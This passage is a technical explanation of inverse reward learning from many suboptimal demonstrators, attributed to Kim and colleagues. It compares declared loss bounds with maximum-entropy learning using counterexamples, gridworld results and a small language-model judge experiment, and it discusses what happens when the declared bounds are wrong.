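Likelihood methods can fail here because many bad demonstrators can outweigh a good one. Suppose there are two actions and the first is better. One good demonstrator almost always takes the first, and two bad ones always take the second. A maximum-entropy learner with β = 1 for everyone concludes that the second action is better by about 0.69, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. With declared bounds, the good demonstrator's small bound rules out this conclusion, and the bad demonstrators' bounds are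 too loose to exclude anything. Giving bad demonstrators a lower β reduces the influence of each one, but enough of them will still outweigh the good one.

Kim and colleagues also construct a case where a learner that uses rankings fails. There are three actions, and the first is best. The data rank one demonstration of the first action and two demonstrations of mostly the second above the third action. The learner puts all the reward on the second action because it appears in more of the comparisons. This counterexample is weaker because it omits the true comparisons between the first action and the second. If we add them, the same learner puts all the reward on the first action, at least when the mixed demonstrations almost always use the second.

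Their gridworld test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal and did not use the rest. The table gives the loss that the recovered reward assigns to the truly optimal policy, averaged over 20 maps.

| Demonstrators | Declared bounds, 1 demonstrator | Declared bounds, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
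|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew one portal, 19 of the 20 ignored any given portal, which explains why maximum entropy barely improved. A weakness of the measure is that a constant reward would score a perfect zero. Kim and colleagues guard against this by choosing the feasible reward that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor baseline policy.

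Their language-model test avoids the weakness, since a constant reward would score 0.5. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, to judge solutions to arithmetic tasks that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool and made dummy calls for the others. The score is how often the trained model preferred a correct solution to one with at most one error. With declared bounds, the score rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. With maximum entropy, it averaged 0.323, so the model preferred the flawed solution about two-thirds of the time.

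### When a declared bound is wrong

All these guarantees assume that the bounds do not exclude the true reward. Suppose the demonstrator who crosses the grey cell has a declared bound of 1 but a true loss of 1.31. The learner then concludes that g is at most 3.65. It still goes around on the original grid, so tests there would not reveal the error. But if the detour took six moves instead of four, the learner would cross when it should go around, and lose 0.19.

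In the setting that Kim and colleagues use, bounds that are too small can rule out the true reward and still leave the learner with a reward to return. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so a constant reward satisfies any set of bounds and the intersection is never empty.

A bound that is too large is safer but less informative. With a bound of 3 instead of 1.4, the grid learner keeps the true weights but can infer only that g is at most 5.87. The coverage condition also becomes harder to meet, because it requires demonstrators whose losses are close to their bounds.

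When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with loose values and gradually tightening them while watching validation performance and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints. This requires a way to judge performance without the inferred reward. Their gridworld test used a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, from those who knew one portal to the one who knew all 20. The method can evidently work with rough bounds, but Kim and colleagues did not vary the bounds to test how wrong they can be before the method fails.
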